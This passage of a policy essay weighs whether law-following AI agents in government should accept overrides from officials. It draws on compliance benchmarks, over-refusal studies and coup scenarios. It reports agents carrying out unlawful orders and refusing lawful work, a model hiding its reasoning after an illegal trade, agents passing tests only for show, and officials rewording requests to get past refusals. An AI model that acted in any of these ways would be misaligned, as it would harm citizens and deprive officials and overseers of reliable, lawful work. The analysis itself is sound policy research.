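A rule about certified toner vendors is not central to what law-following AI is supposed to protect. The Aithos Foundation (2026), in *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance with…*, tested compliance with more serious laws using a tool called LARA. The tool places an agent in a simulated workplace, with email, calendars and customer records, and gives it a task that it can complete only by breaking a provision of the EU's data protection law or its AI Act. A second AI system plays the user and supplies the results of the agent's actions.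 Three AI judges then decide whether the agent broke the law, and human reviewers, including lawyers, correct any errors. The foundation ran twelve models through ten scenarios, for more than 3,000 runs. Average compliance ranged from 7% to 54% across the models, with Claude Opus 4.7 the highest.

In one scenario, a team leader asks for an overview of how engaged employees are, based on their workplace messages. The foundation treats this as inferring emotions at work, which the AI Act prohibits. Every model complied in every run. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.7 warned the user and then went ahead, citing the manager's authority and its instructions not to override explicit orders. An agent under a responsibility override would do the same, but nobody had issued one. The same model resisted much more when a financial company told it not to disclose its data-sharing partnerships to a customer.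 It questioned the instruction every time and complied only 8% of the time.

One criticism of these results was that nobody had told the agents to obey EU law. In a follow-up, *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to*, the foundation told them to and gave them the text of the relevant statutes and worked examples of the breaches to avoid. Average compliance rose from 31% to 44%, and the best model reached about 70%. A commenter objected that the title made it sound as though the agents had broken the law on their own, when the deployer was still ordering the illegal act while also telling them to follow the law. The complaint about the title is fair, but the test matches the case that matters for government work, in which an agent has a general duty to follow the law and an official wants something unlawful.

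The follow-up also measured how often models did things their developers' usage policies forbid. The rates ranged from 2% of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3. These are raw scores from AI judges, and the policies are often vague. Still, the spread suggests that yielding to the deployer isn't inevitable, and that a developer's choices make a big difference.

None of these experiments tested a formal attestation, in which a manager signs a statement that a particular act is lawful, or a rule for when agents must accept one. LARA's simulated user was also designed to wear down resistance and could read the agent's internal reasoning, so LARA's rates don't show how often agents break the law in ordinary use.

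A proper test would give an agent the same unlawful order with no override, with a valid override, and with a defective one, such as a signature for a different mailbox. An agent that proceeds on the valid override is only following its mandate. The defective override is more informative, because if agents accept it, the conditions a legislature writes into the clause won't constrain anybody. Even a good result might not show how agents behave outside the test. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, warns of "performative compliance", in which an agent has only learned to look law-abiding under evaluation and behaves differently once oversight weakens.

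An override may make little difference for the models in these tests, since many of them yield anyway. But a mandate would presumably require agents that do much better, and an override would then remove a protection that worked.

### Deterrence, records and delay

Supporters of overrides can reply that a signature changes the situation even if the agent has to accept it. Officials who sign put themselves at risk, somebody may learn what they did, and the procedure takes time.

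Deterrence is most plausible for officials in the middle ranks. In June 2017, before signing an application to continue surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, an FBI supervisor wanted written confirmation of whether Page had been a source for another agency. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, altered an email to say that Page had not been a source. The supervisor signed and the court approved the surveillance. The Justice Department's inspector general later uncovered the change, and Clinesmith pleaded guilty to making a false statement and received a year's probation.

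Having to sign made the supervisor more careful, as defenders of attestation would predict. But it didn't stop a colleague, who didn't have to sign, from lying. The case is also a warning about outside authorization, because the judge relied on what the FBI said.

Whether an override creates a witness depends on who issues it. If a subordinate has to sign, at least one other person knows about the order and might refuse or talk. This partly offsets the loss described in premise 4, since the process again involves someone who fears prison. If the principal signs alone in a private session with the agent, there is no human witness, and the agent's log is the only evidence of the order.

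That log might be informative. Okamoto and colleagues classified 6,743 answers in which a model recommended an uncertified vendor, and in 94.5% of them the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasons. An auditor reading those answers would usually notice the problem. But Mistral Small, GLM 4.7 Flash and Kimi K2.5 left the regulation out of roughly 11–15% of theirs. Okamoto and colleagues also cite an experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, in which GPT-4 made an illegal insider trade under pressure from its manager and then concealed its reasoning when it reported back. So the log should record the order and the override automatically instead of relying on the agent's account.

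The record also has to survive. When the Iran–Contra affair broke in November 1986, Oliver North and John Poindexter of the US National Security Council staff deleted thousands of electronic messages. They didn't realize that backup tapes existed, and investigators recovered many of the messages. A record outside the principal's control can therefore expose an abuse that the people responsible tried to hide. But it doesn't guarantee punishment. Appeals courts overturned both men's convictions, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other people involved in the affair.

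Delay is the weakest of these replies as long as the principal can sign alone, because signing takes seconds. A longer delay helps only if someone outside the plan finds out in time to act. The hours that soldiers lost in Seoul mattered because legislators knew about martial law and were on their way to the Assembly. If Yoon's target had been a secret archive of mailboxes, the same delay would probably have made no difference.

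### Who can still face punishment

Most of these replies work far better against some principals than others. A principal is punishable, as the term is used here, if investigators and prosecutors are independent of that person, no immunity or pardon is likely, and the unlawful act wouldn't itself change either of these facts. The tax official who opens a neighbour's mailbox usually meets all three conditions, while a president who uses AI agents to stay in office after losing an election may meet none.

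An override leaves much of the protection against the tax official intact, because the official has a career to lose and a false attestation gives prosecutors a clear charge. The main worry is that overrides become routine, which could hide the false attestation among thousands of honest ones. For the president, signing an override adds hardly any risk beyond what the plot already involves, and a president whose plot succeeds may also end up controlling the log. The override therefore removes nearly all the protection in that case, unless it depends on someone the president can't command.

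Rank is only a rough guide to whether someone can be punished. A mayor may be easier to prosecute than a junior intelligence officer whose work is secret. A cabinet secretary who acts against the president's wishes is much more exposed to punishment than one who acts on the president's orders. A private promise of a pardon can also suddenly protect a middle-ranking official, at least for federal crimes. An agent can't reliably tell when this has happened, so it can't simply accept overrides from punishable principals and reject the rest.

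A legislature could bar the president from signing and require a subordinate to do it. The president would then need help from someone who might refuse. If that person has a 5% chance of refusing, the requirement stops 1 plot in 20. If the president can dismiss whoever refuses and ask a second official, equally likely to refuse, the requirement stops 1 in 400, because both officials would have to refuse.

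## Would an agent without an override refuse too much?

The case for an override starts with honest officials, who give nearly all of the orders. An agent that over-refuses, meaning it refuses lawful orders, can delay a benefit payment or a criminal investigation. How much an override would help depends on why the agent refused.

### Why an agent might refuse a lawful order

Sometimes the agent can't see the fact that makes an order lawful. A citizen may have consented over the phone, a judge may have signed a paper warrant, or a laboratory may hold a licence recorded in another agency's database. Factual attestation suits these cases because it supplies the missing fact. Outside authorization works too, and if the agent can look up the warrant in the court's register, nobody has to rely on the official's word. But an attestation adds no information when the principal doesn't know the fact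 either. A commander who can't tell whether a man on a roof is a fighter or a civilian could still attest that the man is a fighter, and the weapon would then fire.

When the law is unsettled, nobody can be sure whether the agent refused too much until a court rules. Suppose a statute requires a warrant for "communications", the official wants to read the citizen's unsent drafts, and no court has ruled on drafts. A factual attestation wouldn't help, because the agent already has all the facts. A legal attestation would give the agent an answer to act on, but a court may later hold the opposite. The official often can't get a ruling in advance, because US federal courts don't give advisory opinions.

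Sometimes the agent will also refuse by mistake. It might apply a repealed statute, or refuse a request for a report on influenza over the word "surveillance". A legal attestation or a responsibility override would make it proceed anyway. A factual attestation might not, because an agent can still misread the law when it has better facts. None of these corrects the mistake, so every copy of the agent will repeat it, and officials would have to sign the same form over and over, much as staff did in the Norwegian hospital system. The developer would do more good by fixing the fault once.

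### What the benchmarks measure

Developers have measured over-refusal for several years, mostly in chatbots and mostly for safety rules rather than laws. A typical benchmark lists requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and measures the share that a model refuses. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) summarizes two early benchmarks. XSTest traced over-refusal to harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, and OR-Bench found the effect across 80,000 prompts and 32 models. The same summary cites a 2025 experiment in which training a model on structured reasoning reduced over-refusal without making it less safe. This suggests that much over-refusal is plain error and that developers can remove some of it.

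Developers' own tests now show very low rates of refusal on harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* (2025) reports 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Claude Opus 4. The rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was higher, at 0.23%. Most of those refusals were on prompts about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking, according to the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers requests in 16 sensitive areas and seven languages. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of the harmless requests when it had no further instructions, and 0.47% under the instructions that Anthropic uses in its consumer app. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest rates in the comparison, at 0.59% and 1.54% respectively. Anthropic revises the test between cards, so rates may differ between years because the questions changed, not because the models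 did.

The app's instructions also raised the share of harmful requests that Opus 5 handled safely, from 96.3% to 98.5%. They made the model both safer and more obstructive, and a mandate would have to manage that trade-off. Greater safety needn't make a model more obstructive, though. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims that the company's newest model is both safer and less obstructive than its predecessor.

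Rates this low depend on the choice of questions. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 realistic questions that a soldier might ask and a model might consider unsafe. They tested 31 general-purpose models. DeepSeek R1 refused 25.8% of the questions, Claude 4.5 Opus 45.1%, GPT 5.2 95.2% and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite 98.2%. The authors work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models, and chose questions they expected models to refuse, so these figures don't show how often models would refuse a soldier in a normal week. But a model can score well on its developer's benchmark and still refuse nearly all questions of this kind from people in a lawful profession.

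Refusal rates also vary by subject outside the military. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave models various personas and three harmless tasks. On average, the models refused 14.68% of the time when asked to judge whether a text was offensive, and 1.37% of the time when asked whether one sentence followed from another. Police work, tax enforcement and intelligence consist largely of subjects that models treat as sensitive.

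### From chatbots to agents, and from safety to law

The best evidence on stating one's authority comes from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 2,390 requests for help that students sent to AI models while defending computer networks against professional attackers in an official competition. All were legitimate. The models refused 12.2% of them, counting answers too vague to be useful as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and none of those about reading logs.

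Some students said they were authorized, for example by writing that they were on the defending team. The models refused 21.8% of these requests, compared with 11.6% of other requests. These students may have been asking for riskier things, so the researchers resubmitted the same tasks without the mention of authorization, and refusals fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely.

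The models in that experiment date from 2024, and nobody had trained them to accept an attestation. But in the purchasing experiment by Okamoto and colleagues, a manager's say-so often accompanied unlawful choices, while here a truthful claim of authority led to more refusals of lawful work. The models had no good way to tell true claims from false ones in either experiment. Under a mandate that relies on factual attestation, agents would need training to recognize a valid one, because writing the rule into a statute wouldn't change how they respond.

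Over-refusal does more damage in agents than in chatbots. A chatbot's user can rephrase a refused question or do the job by hand. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent may fail silently mid-task, leaving a system exposed while reporting that it has finished. Long tasks also give an agent more chances to refuse wrongly. If each step of a 50-step task has an independent 1% chance of a wrongful refusal, at least one will occur in about 40% of tasks. At 0.09% per step, the figure is about 4%.

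Refusing some requests can also make an agent more likely to refuse later ones. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this by putting examples of earlier refusals into an agent's context and then giving it legitimate tasks. With no earlier refusals, six of seven models refused fewer than 1% of these tasks. After 20 refusals, Llama-3.1-8B refused 14.8% and Llama-3.3-70B refused 12.8%, though Qwen3-30B-A3B stayed at 0.8%. A government agent that had turned down several unlawful orders might therefore refuse more of the lawful ones that followed. Starting a fresh session for each order should prevent most of this, but the agent would lose useful background.

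Refusals are also harder to count when the model is an agent. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates refusals in which the model cites harm from those in which it says only that it lacks the necessary tools. On harmful requests, Qwen3-8B gave both reasons about 12% of the time, so a single label would leave out part of the explanation. The distinction would matter a great deal for a law-following agent, because a technician can fix its access to the warrant register, but a missing warrant has to come from a judge. *When Tools Get in the Way* notes that an agent's words can also differ from what it does with its tools, so a test should check whether the mailbox was opened.

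Most of these models refused because a request looked dangerous, whereas a law-following agent has to decide whether an order is lawful. Explaining how to clear a building of armed fighters sounds alarming but is usually lawful. Sending someone's tax file to a campaign office is a crime, even though the order looks like routine clerical work. A test of legal over-refusal would need pairs of orders that differ only in the deciding fact or rule, such as the same mailbox search with a valid warrant and with an expired one. The military questions come closest to this because the people asking would have lawful reasons, but they are chat questions, and the models refused them on safety grounds. The low rates on system cards are therefore encouraging about plain error in general, but they are little evidence of how an agent would handle unsettled law or missing warrants.

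### What wrongful refusals cost

The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues gives the starkest example, an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target and so endangers the allied soldiers who depend on it. Missing facts, such as who is in a building, and unsettled law can both contribute to this error. The law of war requires the weapon to weigh expected harm to civilians against "military advantage", which no formula captures, and states disagree about when a civilian who helps fighters becomes a lawful target.

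This is the strongest case for an override, because no lawyer can answer within seconds. A commander who can see something the weapon can't should be able to tell the weapon about it. But loosening the weapon's standards in every case would kill more civilians, and a commander who sees no more than the weapon does can only guess. The example supports letting commanders give the weapon facts quickly much more than it supports letting them overrule its reading of the law.

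Most refusals would be far less harmful individually but far more common. A law-following agent complies automatically, which comes close to perfect enforcement, and the workshop participants pointed out that people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws. They cited recent research on what would happen if automated monitoring of the whole internet replaced selective enforcement of the EU's data protection law. Rules that regulators seldom apply would start to have real effects, perhaps in ways that legislators never intended. Trade unions have long exploited the effects of strict compliance. In a "work-to-rule", employees follow every regulation to the letter, and the organization slows drastically.

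These refusals aren't strictly over-refusals, because the agent is right that the law forbids the act, so no honest official could attest that it is lawful. A responsibility override would get the work done, but only by authorizing a violation.

The objection that an agent without an override would refuse too much is weaker for the laws that matter most to the safety rationale. Leniency about the warrant requirement benefits officials at citizens' expense, unlike some leniency about speed limits, which benefits drivers. But public bodies must also follow thousands of procedural rules, and refusing to act over a minor breach can do harm without protecting anyone from tyranny. For example, an agent might withhold disaster relief because an office posted a notice one day late.

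An agent might also wrongly refuse some groups more often than others. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an agent that learns during training that men commit more violent crime, and then refuses a man's request that it would have granted to a woman. Anti-discrimination law might prohibit this even if nobody intended it. An override could make the problem harder to notice, since the men would get what they asked for after an extra signature and the developer might never look into the pattern.

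An agent that refuses too much may also lose users. *Law-Following AI* argues that every legal constraint makes an agent less useful to its principal, and expects considerable demand for henchmen wherever the law allows them. It adds that many ordinary people might not mind an agent that cuts a few corners. A mandate can forbid government offices to buy henchmen, but frustrated officials could still paste their work into a private chatbot or give it to a contractor. The political reaction may be worse, because a mandate that blocks too much lawful work may be repealed before it can help stop a coup. FitzGerald and colleagues already conclude that closed military models should aim for zero refusals. They mean refusals of legitimate questions, but a model that never refuses a soldier's question is unlikely to refuse an unlawful order. O'Keefe and colleagues say that perhaps the most significant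 objection to their proposal is that it could slow the government's adoption of AI.

### Cures that give nobody a key

Overrides are only one way to address these problems, and for several of them a poor one. When an agent simply gets the law wrong, the natural remedy is better legal reasoning. O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, and that OpenAI's o3 had earned several A+ grades by the spring of 2025. But exams supply all the relevant facts, and an agent that reasons well may still be unable to find out whether a warrant exists. Connecting agents to court registers and licence databases would do more to solve that problem than another improvement in reasoning.

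Developers can also change the rule that causes the refusals. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ran with filters, separate from the model itself, that blocked a lot of legitimate defensive programming. For Opus 5, Anthropic changed the filters without giving any user the power to override them. They allowed searches for weaknesses in source code, which are mostly the work of defenders, but still blocked searches in compiled programs, which are more often the work of attackers. By Anthropic's own measurements, the new filters blocked far less defensive work and caught nearly as many harmful requests.

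A mandate could do the same by binding agents to fewer laws. If it covers only laws on matters such as bodily harm, unlawful searches and election interference, the agent no longer has to consider the notice posted a day late. This is the best answer to the perfect-enforcement objection, but it doesn't help with core laws that are vague. The US Constitution, for instance, forbids "unreasonable" searches, and no sensible legislature would leave that rule out just because agents would have to interpret it.

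For such questions an agent could ask a lawyer. It would weigh the advice and could still refuse, which it could not do under legal attestation. O'Keefe and colleagues think that agents should consult a lawyer in some situations, but that doing so on every legal question would make them dramatically less efficient. The amount of lawyers' time needed depends on how often the agent is in doubt. Suppose an office gives 10,000 orders a day, the agent has doubts about 1% of them, and each answer takes a lawyer 15 minutes. The answers would take 25 hours a day, enough work for about three full-time lawyers. If the agent has doubts about 10%, the office needs more than thirty. A specialized AI lawyer would be quicker and cheaper, but if it runs on the same model as the agent, it will probably make the same mistakes.

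Developers can also loosen the rules for particular people after checking who they are. OpenAI plans to give vetted security teams a version of GPT-6 Astra that refuses fewer legitimate defensive requests, according to The Next Web (2026). Under such a scheme, the students in the cyber competition wouldn't have had to justify their requests in each message. Vetting suits professions better than officials under suspicion, because a vetted police officer can still order an unlawful search.

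Finally, an office can keep people who are able to do the work. The mandate restrains only the agent, so an official who is sure that a refused order is lawful can ask a human colleague to carry it out. The order then again needs the agreement of someone who might refuse, which is the condition the safety rationale depends on. This is slow, and it will stop working if the office no longer has anyone who knows how to do the job.

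### How a risk threshold works

An agent that is allowed to take some legal risk needs a limit on that risk. O'Keefe and colleagues don't give one, so the 70% used here is only an illustration. Before acting, the agent estimates the chance that the act is illegal, and it refuses only if the estimate is above 70%. It would never steer Senator Stephens's bus off the bridge, and it would refuse to open the mailbox with no consent or warrant on file, where its estimate is perhaps 95%. It would read the unsent drafts if it put the chance of illegality at 50%.

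Suppose an agency gives 1,000 orders. The agent rates 900 of them at 1%, 60 at 30%, 30 at 60% and 10 at 95%. Suppose also that these estimates are accurate, so that 30% of the orders it rates at 30% really are unlawful. On average, three possible thresholds would then give these results:

| The agent refuses above | Orders refused | Lawful orders among them | Unlawful orders carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
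| 70% | 10 | 0.5 | 45 |
| 50% | 40 | 12.5 | 27 |
| 20% | 100 | 54.5 | 9 |

With a 70% threshold for refusal, over-refusal nearly disappears without any override, but the agent carries out 45 unlawful orders, including 18 that it thought more likely unlawful than lawful. A threshold that high makes sense only where a wrongful refusal does more than twice as much damage as a wrongful act. That may be true of a late notice but is hardly ever true of killing someone, so a sensible mandate would set different thresholds for different laws.

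A threshold differs from an override mainly in that a legislature or regulator sets it in advance for everybody, and the person giving an order can't raise it for that order. Developers can already build something like this. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make the model refuse more readily for users the company has flagged as high risk, and those users can't reverse the setting. President Palmer could sign an override for the assassination, but under a threshold she would have to lower the agent's estimate from near certainty to below 70%, either by deceiving it about the facts or by finding a very persuasive legal argument.

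She could still split the plan into steps that each look innocent, such as requesting the senator's travel schedule and then a list of flaws in the bus's software. She could also keep rewording the request. If one wording in 20 produces an estimate below the threshold, and the results are independent, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. The agent would therefore need to judge whole plans and know about earlier refusals of the same request. But knowing about earlier refusals conflicts with using fresh sessions to keep refusals from spreading.

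A threshold also works only as well as the estimates behind it. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 stated an answer confidently when it was unsure. With a 70% threshold, an agent that estimates 95% when it should estimate 60% will refuse orders the rule allows. An agent that makes the opposite error will open mailboxes it should leave shut.

Facts the agent can't observe remain the best argument for some kind of override, since better reasoning can't reveal a conversation that nobody wrote down. US police may enter a home without a warrant if somebody inside urgently needs help, and an agent that controls the door lock may have only an officer's word that there was a scream. Even then, the agent can treat the officer's word as evidence without being bound by it. If officers who report a scream are right nine times out of ten, the report alone lowers the chance of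 an unlawful entry to about 10%, and the agent unlocks the door. If the hallway microphone recorded silence, the estimate goes back up, so the agent's other evidence can still count against a false report.

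## Who should have the last word on what the law allows?

An official and an agent can agree on every fact and still disagree about the law. The official may think the warrant statute leaves out unsent drafts, while the agent thinks it covers them. One reading has to prevail, and if the official can't override the agent, it will be the agent's reading.

### The democratic objection

Supporters of overrides can object that giving the agent the last word is undemocratic. Voters chose the president, and they can punish the president's party if the administration's lawyers stretch the law too far. The agent's reading of the Constitution comes from training by a private company, whose staff voters can't elect or remove. One model could also apply the same reading to every order in every department on the same day, which no government lawyer can do. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) warns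 that AI agents could make legal doctrine more centralized and brittle.

An agent with the last word might have blocked the Emancipation Proclamation. In September 1862 Abraham Lincoln announced that he would use his war powers to free the slaves in rebel territory. Benjamin Curtis, a former Supreme Court justice who had dissented when the Court denied citizenship to Black Americans in *Dred Scott*, published a pamphlet arguing that the president had no such power. Roger Taney, who had written the *Dred Scott* opinion, was still chief justice. An agent that read the law as Curtis did would have refused to send out Lincoln's orders, and an agent that tried to predict the ruling of Taney's Court would probably have refused too.

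But statutes are also democratic. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law-following is an especially attractive way to constrain AI in a democracy, because democratically enacted laws have a legitimacy that a developer's values lack. If Congress has plainly forbidden a search and the president orders it anyway, an agent that refuses is siding with one elected branch against another. The democratic objection is therefore strongest where the Constitution leaves the decision to the president or where the law is unclear, though a plotter will claim that the law is unclear even when it is clear.

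The objection also gets stronger as agents replace people, because once no human colleague is left to do a job the agent refuses, its refusal is a veto. But the safety rationale is also strongest then, so automation doesn't settle the argument for either side.

Some writers on military AI want governments to keep control over systems they buy from private vendors. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) argues that authorized personnel should be able to reject or override a model's outputs. In that proposal, the model only gives advice and can't trigger the use of force directly, so a commander who rejects the advice still has to find someone to carry out the attack. This differs from a principal override, which makes the agent carry it out.

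### The president's lawyers

In the United States, the objection also has a constitutional form. Article II gives the executive power to the president, who must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Executive branch lawyers cite these words as the source of the president's power to issue binding interpretations of law, usually through the attorney general or the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). President Trump put this principle into a February 2025 executive order that bars federal employees from advancing, in their official work, any interpretation of law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's.

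An AI agent isn't a federal employee, but a government could easily extend the order to cover it. One argument against letting Congress require agents that would still refuse is that the president can't execute the laws if the government's tools follow someone else's reading of them. But Congress already decides much of what agencies may buy and use. Even soldiers don't owe complete deference. US military law lets a court infer that an order was lawful unless it was patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime.

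Deference is easy to defend when the stakes are low. A federal statute bans TikTok on government devices if ByteDance, or an entity that ByteDance owns, provides the app. ByteDance kept a 19.9% stake in the app's new US company. In July 2026, government lawyers concluded that officials could use TikTok again. Techdirt, which reported the decision, thought it contradicted the plain words of the law, and an AI agent might agree. But if the agent defers and the lawyers are wrong, some phones will have an app they shouldn't, and Congress can rewrite the statute.

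On 1 August 2002, the head of OLC, Jay Bybee, signed a memo that his deputy John Yoo had largely drafted about the federal law that makes torture a crime. OLC concluded that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as intense as the pain of serious injury, such as organ failure or death. It also argued that Congress couldn't constitutionally apply the law to interrogations that the president ordered as commander in chief. In a second secret memo that day, OLC approved ten techniques for use on a CIA prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. The CIA waterboarded him at least 83 times that month.

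The first memo leaked in June 2004. Jack Goldsmith, who by then ran OLC, withdrew it the same month, and the office published a replacement in December that dropped the narrow definition. But in a footnote, OLC said it didn't believe its earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would change. It approved waterboarding again in 2005 and withdrew the last of these opinions only in 2009. The attorney general then announced that the Justice Department would not prosecute interrogators who had stayed within OLC's advice in good faith.

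Defenders of deference can point out that a head of OLC appointed by the same president rejected the 2002 definition. But that correction took 22 months, and the memo was secret for nearly all of that time, so nobody outside the government could challenge it. Inside the government, CIA officers relied on the advice, while the FBI's director kept his agents out of the harsh interrogations. Identical AI agents under a rule of legal attestation would all have had to accept the advice.

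People rarely refuse in this way once lawyers have approved an order. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) found it very difficult to name American troops who had disobeyed an order because they thought it illegal, and explained that most orders come with some "veneer of legality". This is some evidence against holding AI agents to a stricter standard than people, since the human check they would replace was already weak when a legal memo supported the order. It also suggests that anyone planning an abuse would try to get such a memo.

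### A general with a memo

Davidson (2026) imagines such a plot in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*. General Rennick commands a corps of autonomous armoured vehicles, drones and robots through a coordinating AI, which can direct all of them without human involvement. He orders it to send the corps to Washington and secure the Capitol. He supports the order with an OLC memo concluding that the deployment would be lawful under the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops inside the country in some emergencies. The memo arrives through verified channels. The AI thinks the memo's reasoning is unsound, and it has no other evidence that anyone has invoked the Act. It also doesn't know that the new head of OLC is an associate of Rennick's.

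Davidson writes that if the AI proceeds, it risks assisting a coup that the Supreme Court may regard as illegal. If it refuses, it puts its own legal judgment above that of a legitimate and authoritative legal body.

The scenario makes the case for deference look weaker than it is, because the reader knows about the general's friend and the AI doesn't. As far as the AI can tell, the same memo could have come from an honest office during a real attack on the Capitol. In that case, an AI that insisted on its own reading might leave members of Congress in the hands of gunmen. It might also be wrong about the memo's reasoning.

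But the AI could accept all of OLC's legal reasoning and still refuse. The Insurrection Act gives its powers to the president, not to generals, and requires the president to issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse. Whether the president has acted is a question of fact, and OLC's authority covers questions of law. The AI could tell Rennick that it will move when it receives the president's order, and contact the White House and the secretary of defense in the meantime. This might delay the response to a real emergency by a few minutes, but it would probably expose a coup led by a general.

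The AI could also treat the memo as evidence about the law, much as it might treat an officer's word as evidence about a scream. Suppose that before seeing the memo it puts the chance that the order is unlawful at 95%, and that OLC approves 95% of the lawful orders it reviews. If OLC is careful and approves only 2% of unlawful orders, the memo should lower the AI's estimate to about 29%. If OLC would sign whatever Rennick wanted, the estimate should stay at about 95%. Both figures leave out the AI's low opinion of the memo's reasoning, which should raise the estimate. The memo's value as evidence therefore depends almost entirely on its author's independence, which the AI in the scenario can't observe.

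The case is harder if the president is part of the plot and signs the proclamation, because that supplies the missing fact and OLC has approved the law. The courts might not help, because the Supreme Court held in *Martin v. Mott* (1827) that the president alone decides whether an emergency justifies calling out the militia. Ghiotto (2025), in a law review article on presidential coups, traces how the Insurrection Act and OLC opinions can give an order a "gloss of lawfulness". The military may then lead the coup instead of serving as the final check on it. An agent that must defer to the executive's lawyers offers no protection against a president. An agent with its own judgment might still conclude that no emergency power covers using troops to stop Congress from meeting.

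### The agent's own reading

That kind of judgment is most reliable in extreme cases, where nearly every lawyer outside the plot would agree with the agent. On closer questions, it may not be stable. Kolt cites research on both sides of whether AI systems can do a judge's work. In one of the critical studies, *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Jonathan Choi found that models' readings of legal texts varied a lot with the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. This sensitivity to wording would help an official who keeps rewording a refused request.

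If the AI's reading of the law were more stable, a different worry would be that the developer had produced that reading, deliberately or not, and could change it in the next version. A developer facing an antitrust investigation might have an interest in how the government's AI agents understand the law on searching corporate records. Even if nobody ordered anything unlawful, the agents could refuse certain searches slightly more often than a court would want, and the investigators might never learn why.

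Publishing the agent's legal positions would help, because judges, legislators and opposing lawyers could dispute them before anyone relied on them. OLC's interrogation advice did not get this scrutiny while it was secret. But the agent would still have discretion in new cases, which will include some of the most important orders.

### Judges, predicted and real

The agent could instead set aside its own opinion about unsent drafts and predict how a court would rule. This applies Holmes's argument in *The Path of the Law* (1897) that law consists of predictions of what courts will in fact do. This approach partly answers the democratic objection, since the agent defers to a public institution and anyone can later compare its predictions with real rulings.

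Predicting judges is a different task from reading the law well. In *Judge AI* (2025), which Kolt also cites, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges had responded to sympathy and largely ignored precedent. Changing the model's instructions did not make it behave more like the judges. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may predict better. But a mandate would have to specify whether an agent should predict judges or read the law well, because an agent that accurately predicted these judges would sometimes depart from precedent.

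An agent can't determine what the law allows by predicting court rulings when no court will hear the case. In 2010 the father of Anwar al-Awlaki, a US citizen living in Yemen, asked a federal court to stop the government from killing his son. The judge dismissed the suit, holding that the father lacked standing (the legal right to bring the case) and that the question belonged to the political branches. OLC had already approved the killing in a secret memo, and a US drone killed al-Awlaki in September 2011. An agent could have correctly predicted that the courts would not intervene, but that prediction would not have settled whether the killing was lawful.

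Surveillance raises the same problem. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten, explains that presidents claim an inherent power to authorize surveillance for foreign intelligence. This claim has become the executive branch's standard argument that such surveillance is lawful, and courts have mostly denied standing to people who wanted to test it. If an agent assumes it may act whenever courts are unlikely to rule, the president gets the last word on every question that judges decline to answer.

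One repair is to have the agent predict what a court would hold if forced to decide. That gives the agent an answer about al-Awlaki, but no real ruling will ever show whether the answer was right, so the prediction is hard to distinguish from the agent's own opinion. The mandate would also need to specify which court. If Rennick expects to replace the justices after his coup, an accurate prediction of what the new ones will say about it is useless.

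Real courts avoid most of these difficulties. They are independent of the official giving the order, hear both sides and usually publish their reasons, but they are slow. In June 2025 the Trump administration sent roughly 4,000 National Guard soldiers and 700 Marines to Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids (Penn CERL, *Federal Troop Deployments to Quell Civil Unrest*, 2025), and California sued. The trial over whether the troops had unlawfully done police work ended on 13 August. The judge ruled against the government on 2 September, about twelve weeks after the deployment began, when most of the troops had left.

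Courts can also disagree with each other. On 7 April 2023 a federal judge in Texas suspended the government's approval of the abortion pill mifepristone. Within an hour, a federal judge in Washington State ordered the government not to reduce the pill's availability in 17 states and the District of Columbia. The Supreme Court put the Texas order on hold two weeks later. An AI agent working for the drug regulator could not have followed both orders if it had to obey every judge immediately.

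More worrying still, a rule of immediate obedience would let one judge redirect every agent in the government. There are more than 600 federal district judges, and plaintiffs can sometimes choose a courthouse where they know which judge will hear the case. Human officials would take days to carry out a surprising order, giving the government time to appeal, but agents might comply everywhere within seconds. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that district judges probably lack the power to issue orders that protect people beyond the parties to a case. Requiring agents to treat each district ruling as law for the whole country would give a single judge more power than the Court now allows.

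The opposite danger is that the executive ignores the courts. A Lawfare article points out that a president could defy a lower court and then decline to appeal, leaving higher courts no clear way to intervene. In 1861 Taney, sitting alone, ruled that only Congress could suspend prisoners' right to challenge their detention, and Lincoln's army kept the prisoner anyway. A law-following agent in charge of the prison might have released him. Agents that obey courts would therefore give judges a workforce that carries out their orders whether or not the president agrees, which judges have never had. How welcome that would be depends partly on whether the next president to defy a court is more like Lincoln or Rennick.

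### Anthropic and the Pentagon

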